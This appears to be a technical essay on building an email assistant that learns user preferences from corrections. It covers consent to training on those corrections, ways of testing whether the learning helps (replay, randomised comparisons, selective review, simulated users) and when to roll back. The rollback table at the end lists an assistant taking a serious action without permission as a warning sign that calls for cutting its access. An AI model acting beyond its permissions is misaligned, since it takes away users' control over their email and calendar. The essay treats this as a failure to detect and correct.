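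The assistant should show a new user each rule it has inferred before relying on it. It might ask, "You shortened three replies about meeting times. Should I keep these to three sentences?" and offer "yes", "only for this client" and "no". The user can then catch a wrong inference that the assistant couldn't have detected. People will click "yes" without reading, so the assistant should trust a confirmed rule less than one the user wrote. Confirming a rule about style must never change what the assistant is permitted to do.

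ECHO handles early habits similarly. After a user has turned all the titles red, the editor suggests the same colour next time and leaves the choice to the user. Accepting a correct guess takes one click, and a wrong guess does no damage.

Early rules should also have a narrow scope. If the user shortens a reply to one client, the assistant should at first shorten only similar messages to that client.

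The assistant can let a rule it learned in a user's first two weeks lapse after 30 days unless the user has confirmed it or later edits support it. An established preference shouldn't expire just because it is old, but these early rules are based on a handful of edits, some of which may have been experiments.

A reset is useful when the user can't tell which lesson is causing the problem. Users should be able to clear everything the assistant has learned, or only what it has learned since a certain date. Preferences and permissions need separate resets, because a user who wants the assistant to forget a writing style may still want it to manage the calendar. Resetting preferences must not restore a permission the user has withdrawn. A reset can't remove what a shared model has learned from the user's corrections, and the assistant should make that clear.

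Finally, users need to know when the assistant's behaviour changes. Microsoft tells designers to limit disruptive changes when a system adapts, and its design library distinguishes comprehensive updates from immediate, partial ones. An email assistant can apply a small learned change to the next draft and explain it with a line such as "shorter, like your last two edits". It should tell users about a new model in advance and list the actions that will return to an earlier stage.

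*Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* leaves open how a system should balance learned preferences against conflicting signals from the current situation. In a new user's first weeks, the system should usually follow the current signals, because the learned preferences are based on little evidence.

### Consent to training on corrections

A user who lets the assistant learn from their edits has not necessarily agreed to let the developer train a shared model on them. The providers' current terms differ:

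| Provider | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (Copilot) | Trains unless the user opts out | No training |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains if the user's setting allows it | No training by default |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex) | Trains unless the user opts out | No training by default |

GitHub's terms mention corrections most directly. Since 24 April 2026, the data GitHub may use from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans has included "outputs accepted or modified by you", as well as ratings and the code around the cursor. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories in storage, but it may use code from them that Copilot processes while the user works.

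Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents training on users' conversations as their choice, which new users make when they sign up. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the same change less favourably. Anthropic previously trained on conversations only if users turned the setting on, and now does so unless they turn it off. Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference matters most for new users who click through the sign-up screens. Anthropic keeps their data for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they don't. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the version in force since July 2026 leaves users' control over training unchanged.

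Users can share more data than they intend when they rate a response. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down may release the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from the user's ID. A new user who clicks thumbs down on a draft probably thinks they are teaching their own assistant, and may not realise that a client's email in the conversation could be included. Settings can also cover less than users expect. The ChatGPT setting doesn't affect training on full coding environments in Codex, for which OpenAI has a separate control.

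Opting out later doesn't fully reverse earlier data collection or training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the company stops using stored conversations in future training, but the data stays in models already trained and in training runs that have begun. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says GitHub will stop collecting data as soon as a user opts out, but users have to ask separately for earlier data to be deleted.

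For users in the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub treats AI development as a "legitimate interest", a legal ground for processing personal data that doesn't require consent but applies only if users' rights don't override the company's interest. Users can object to this processing and have the right to see, correct and delete their data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that relies on legitimate interest to tell people about the right to object no later than its first communication with them, clearly and separately from other information. For an assistant, that means during onboarding. If the company relies on consent instead, it must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

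Sometimes a user can't decide alone whether to allow training on their data. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) bars people from using personal Copilot plans with the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. Email raises the same problem, because a user's corrections usually contain the words of a client who hasn't agreed to training. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation. The exclusion probably doesn't cover a draft that repeats a client's message, because the draft is part of the conversation.

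A developer who builds an email assistant on a provider's business interface starts from a better position, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on that data by default. OpenAI lets an organisation opt in for a whole project, so a developer could share users' corrections by changing one setting, but it would be wrong to do so without asking the users.

The best time to ask users for permission to train on their corrections is after the first few weeks, when the assistant can show them one of their own corrections as an example of what it would share. Training on their corrections should stay off until then, and the assistant should keep learning the preferences of users who refuse. The developer should store each user's choice with every correction, so that later training runs can exclude any the developer has no permission to use.

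## Testing whether the learning helps

A drop in corrections is the obvious sign that an assistant has learned, but it can also happen because the user has stopped reading the drafts, given up on them or started handing over only easy emails.

Suppose a careful reviewer would find 40 of an assistant's 100 drafts unacceptable, and each of those needs 50 words changed. In the first month the user reads every draft and fixes all 40, so the edit distance averages 2,000 / 100 = 20 words per draft. The other columns show what could happen later if the assistant learns nothing.

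| | First month | User reads only half the drafts | User rewrites the worst 20 from scratch | User hands over mostly easy emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Unacceptable drafts | 40 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Drafts the user edits | 40 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Average edit distance, in words | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acceptable drafts | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The edit distance halves in each case. A user who skims sends 20 bad drafts unchanged, and a user who writes replies from scratch leaves no edits in the log. The last column assumes the assistant gets 90% of easy emails and 30% of hard ones right, while the user's mix changes from 50 easy and 50 hard emails to 100 easy and 20 hard. The share of acceptable drafts then rises from 60% to 80%, though the assistant is no better at either kind. A developer therefore has to compare results for the same kind of email.

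Some of these problems occur with software that doctors already use to draft replies to patients. In a simulation described in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts, so most drafts left no edits to measure.

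Edit distance also leaves out time spent reading. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts read for significantly longer and saved no time replying.

A large edit also doesn't prove that the draft was bad. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that people made about 300 edits per abstract without improving its final quality. The edits improved the weakest passages but tended to make the best ones worse.

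### Replay and scope

The easiest test to run is a replay, which needs no users. The developer holds back the most recent month of corrections, lets the assistant learn from the earlier ones, and then gives it the held-back emails with their context from the log. The developer splits the log by date because the test would be too easy if edits from the same conversation appeared in both parts.

The developer should count how many of its old mistakes the assistant now avoids, and how many drafts it makes worse among those the user had read and left unchanged. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a similar test, which compared AI replies with those written by health professionals. The researchers conclude that doctors may take longer to edit the AI's replies than to write their own.

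A replay is more reliable for facts than for style. The user's final text began as an edit of the old draft, so a new draft may differ from it and still be better. For a rule about length, counting sentences is a fairer test than measuring the edit distance to that final text. A replay also can't show how the user would react to the new draft.

The next test uses emails just outside a rule's scope. If the rule is "no more than three sentences in replies to clients about meeting times", the test set might include an email from a colleague asking about a meeting time and one from a client asking for contract details. The assistant should write much the same drafts with the rule on and off. Drafts vary from one run to the next, so the developer should generate several with each setting.

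Some cases fall in between, such as a client who proposes a new time and asks why the project is late. Feng and colleagues label a preference as dominating the answer, supporting it, or being irrelevant, which helps with these cases. A developer can write such cases by copying the simulated users in the TellOnce tests. Zhou and colleagues gave each simulated user a profile of preferences with conditions and exceptions, and showed the agent only the user's messages.

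### Comparison with learning switched off

The developer needs to assign real users at random to two comparable groups that differ only in whether the assistant applies what it has learned. The results must include people who stop using the assistant, because otherwise the average would leave out users it has failed. To test the effect on a single user, the assistant can randomly switch its learned rules on or off each week.

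The main measure should be the share of drafts that an independent reviewer finds acceptable. It should not closely resemble the training reward, as Cursor's measures for Composer probably did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 60% to 66%, the developer needs about 1,000 reviewed drafts in each group, and more if the drafts come from only a few users.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows how much such a comparison can depend on the model. With Claude Opus 5, people preferred answers that used their stored memories by 48.1% to 36.5%, whereas with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. The researchers picked pairs in which memory changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't describe everyday use, but they suggest that developers should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

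The judges should be people, since automatic judges in the same study favoured memory too often. But when ten participants repeated some of their judgements three days later, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of cases.

### Uncorrected outputs, user groups and removed rules

The developer sends a careful reviewer a random sample of uncorrected outputs to find mistakes that users miss. In the example, the user who reads only half the drafts leaves 80 untouched, and 20 of those are bad. A random sample of 20 of the untouched drafts would contain about five bad ones, compared with none in the first month. The reviewer should not know whether the learning was on.

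The developer should break down all these results by user group. If the share of acceptable drafts rises by 8 points for 80% of users and falls by 7 points for the rest, the average still rises by 5. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports such a reversal in editing. Authors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, but authors with doctorates edited the AI-written abstracts more. For an email assistant, useful groups include new users, experienced users, and people who write in different languages.

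Finally, the developer removes a rule and replays the emails it used to affect. Without the three-sentence rule, replies should return to their earlier length. If they stay short, the assistant may have stored a second copy of the rule, be imitating past emails in the prompt, or have learned the preference through fine-tuning. In any of these cases, a user who deletes the rule will still get short replies, even if the rule has disappeared from the screen.

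### Choosing what to review

When most outputs are fine, a reviewer who checks a random sample spends much of their time on outputs that need no change. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to pick the outputs that most need a costly reviewer, called the editor, who may be an expert or a stronger AI system. The editor either confirms an output or changes it, and the system gets this verdict only for outputs it sends for review.

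The method tracks two error rates:

- The Type I error is the share of reviewed outputs that the editor confirms unchanged.
- The Type II error is the share of skipped outputs that the editor would have changed.

Suppose the system sends 20 of 100 drafts to an editor, who changes 12. The other 8 didn't need changes, so the Type I error is 8/20, or 40%. If 16 of the 80 skipped drafts also needed changes, the Type II error is 16/80, or 20%, but the developer never sees those 16.

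The aim is to make the Type II error as small as possible while keeping the Type I error below a limit ε and the cost of reviewing within a budget. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the best rule sends output z to the editor when

η(z) > α + β · c(z).

η(z) is the probability that the editor would change the output, c(z) is the time needed to review it, and α is the base threshold for every output. β is the extra probability required for each unit of review time, and is zero when the budget doesn't limit how much can be reviewed. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 per minute, a reply that takes one minute to review needs a probability above 0.4. A reply that takes four minutes needs a probability above 0.7, so the system would not request a review if the probability were 0.6.

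In practice nobody knows η, α or β in advance. The researchers' algorithm, EDIT, estimates η and updates the threshold after each batch:

α(new) = max(0, α + γ · (share confirmed − ε)),

where γ sets the size of the step. If ε is 0.5, γ is 0.1 and the editor confirms four of five outputs, α rises by 0.03 and the system becomes more selective. EDIT also raises β just enough to keep each batch within budget. After T batches, the average Type I error is guaranteed to be at most ε + (1 + γ) / (γT), whatever outputs arrive. With γ = 0.1 and 250 batches, the extra term is 4.4 percentage points. There is no such guarantee for the Type II error, and a system that reviewed nothing would also keep the Type I error within its limit.

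Mirrokni and colleagues tested EDIT on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to questions from four benchmarks. The system could send the editor up to five of the ten answers in each of 250 batches. The table compares having EDIT pick the answers, using a small model that learned from the editor's verdicts, with asking Llama itself to pick them.

| Benchmark | Needed edits found: EDIT | Needed edits found: Llama | Reviewed answers that needed an edit: EDIT | Reviewed answers that needed an edit: Llama |
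|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 78% | 62% | 47% | 44% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 70% | 24% | 66% | 47% |
| PopQA (facts) | 41% | 22% | 75% | 75% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 64% | 31% | 59% | 45% |

EDIT leads partly because it sent more answers. On PopQA, the published figures imply that it sent about 770 answers and Llama about 415, and that the same proportion of each set needed edits. EDIT's improvement in selection is clearest on MMLU-Pro, where the answers Llama chose were no more likely to need an edit than randomly chosen ones.

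The results may also overstate how well the learned score works, because the system drew its batches repeatedly from a fixed pool. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so most answers came up several times in 2,500 draws, and part of the score's success could have come from repeats of answers the editor had already changed. An email assistant rarely handles the same email twice, so it might not get this benefit.

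The experiments did not involve real users or test personal taste. The researchers counted an answer as needing an edit if the benchmark marked it wrong, and these labels matched a human annotator's on 96.5% of 200 answers. Matters of taste, such as whether to send a client two sentences or four, have no answer key. The researchers also didn't test whether training on the corrections improves a model.

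For an email assistant, EDIT is most promising for finding factual mistakes. It can't replace the random sample, because outputs chosen for being suspicious don't show how common mistakes are overall. A developer who can review 20 outputs a week might choose half of them at random, which would also reveal mistakes in outputs that EDIT scores as unlikely to contain them.

### Simulated users and real ones

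With a simulated user, the developer knows the true preference and can check whether the assistant has learned it. The developer can also change the preference overnight, replay the same month with ten versions of the assistant, and try a bad version without harming anyone. Only real users can show whether people notice mistakes, bother to correct them and find the assistant worth keeping.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The same AI agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with the simulators. The simulators volunteered more information and complained less. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and almost never wrote a short message.

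Simulated users also tend to rate agents too generously. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic score did not match people's judgments either. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. The participants were playing customers with assigned problems, so people with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more.

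Better instructions don't reliably make a simulator more realistic. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *SimulatorArena* (2025) had more success with profiles of users' knowledge and writing style, which raised the correlation between simulated and human judgements from 0.61 to 0.77 on maths tutoring and document writing.

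Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged user simulators by how well assistants trained with them performed. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The copy trained with a model playing a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

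This seems to conflict with the customer-service study, in which simulators fine-tuned to behave like people were less like real people than most general models were. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A simulated customer has to follow detailed instructions, which small fine-tuned models do badly, whereas Suh and colleagues used open conversations with only a general goal. A developer can't assume that a simulator validated for one job will work for another.

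A simulator used for learning from corrections has to object when a real user would. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) proposes measuring this directly by comparing a simulator's criticism with that of real users in 4,000 recorded conversations. Simulators can also edit too much. Gröner and Chiou needed the same preliminary check that CIPHER's simulated user uses to stop GPT-4o from rewriting good summaries.

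Simulation is most useful for choosing which versions to test live. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) used it this way in twelve studies with industry partners, but warns that its error margins don't cover the gap between simulated and real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many versions with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. These people should come from several user groups, because *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites evidence that simulators hide differences between groups.

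### Warning signs and when to roll back

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version of the assistant's rules or weights. The developer should set the conditions for a rollback before release, and should need less evidence to roll back than to release, because an unnecessary rollback usually leads only to some extra editing. Suppose reviewers accept 55% of 400 drafts with learning on and 63% of 400 with it off. The difference is −8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points if the drafts are independent, so the developer should roll back. If the difference were −4 points, it would make sense to stop adding users and review more drafts.

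A rollback should undo only the faulty learning, so that one bad rule doesn't erase everything a user has taught the assistant. The developer should keep the log of corrections, avoid restoring withdrawn permissions, and tell users about any emails or calendar changes that need repair.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Edits fall, but reviewers find as many bad drafts | Stop using edit distance as a measure of success, and check whether users still read the drafts |
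| Users discard more drafts or hand over fewer hard emails | Compare results for the same kind of email, and ask some of these users why |
| A rule changes drafts outside its scope | Suspend the rule, narrow it and repeat the scope test |
| The average improves but one group gets worse results | Roll back for that group |
| Behaviour stays the same after a rule is removed | Look for copies of the rule, and restore earlier weights if fine-tuning is the cause |
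| Reviewers accept clearly fewer drafts with learning on than off | Roll back to the last version that passed |
| The assistant takes a serious action without permission | Cut off its access and roll back at once, even after a single case |
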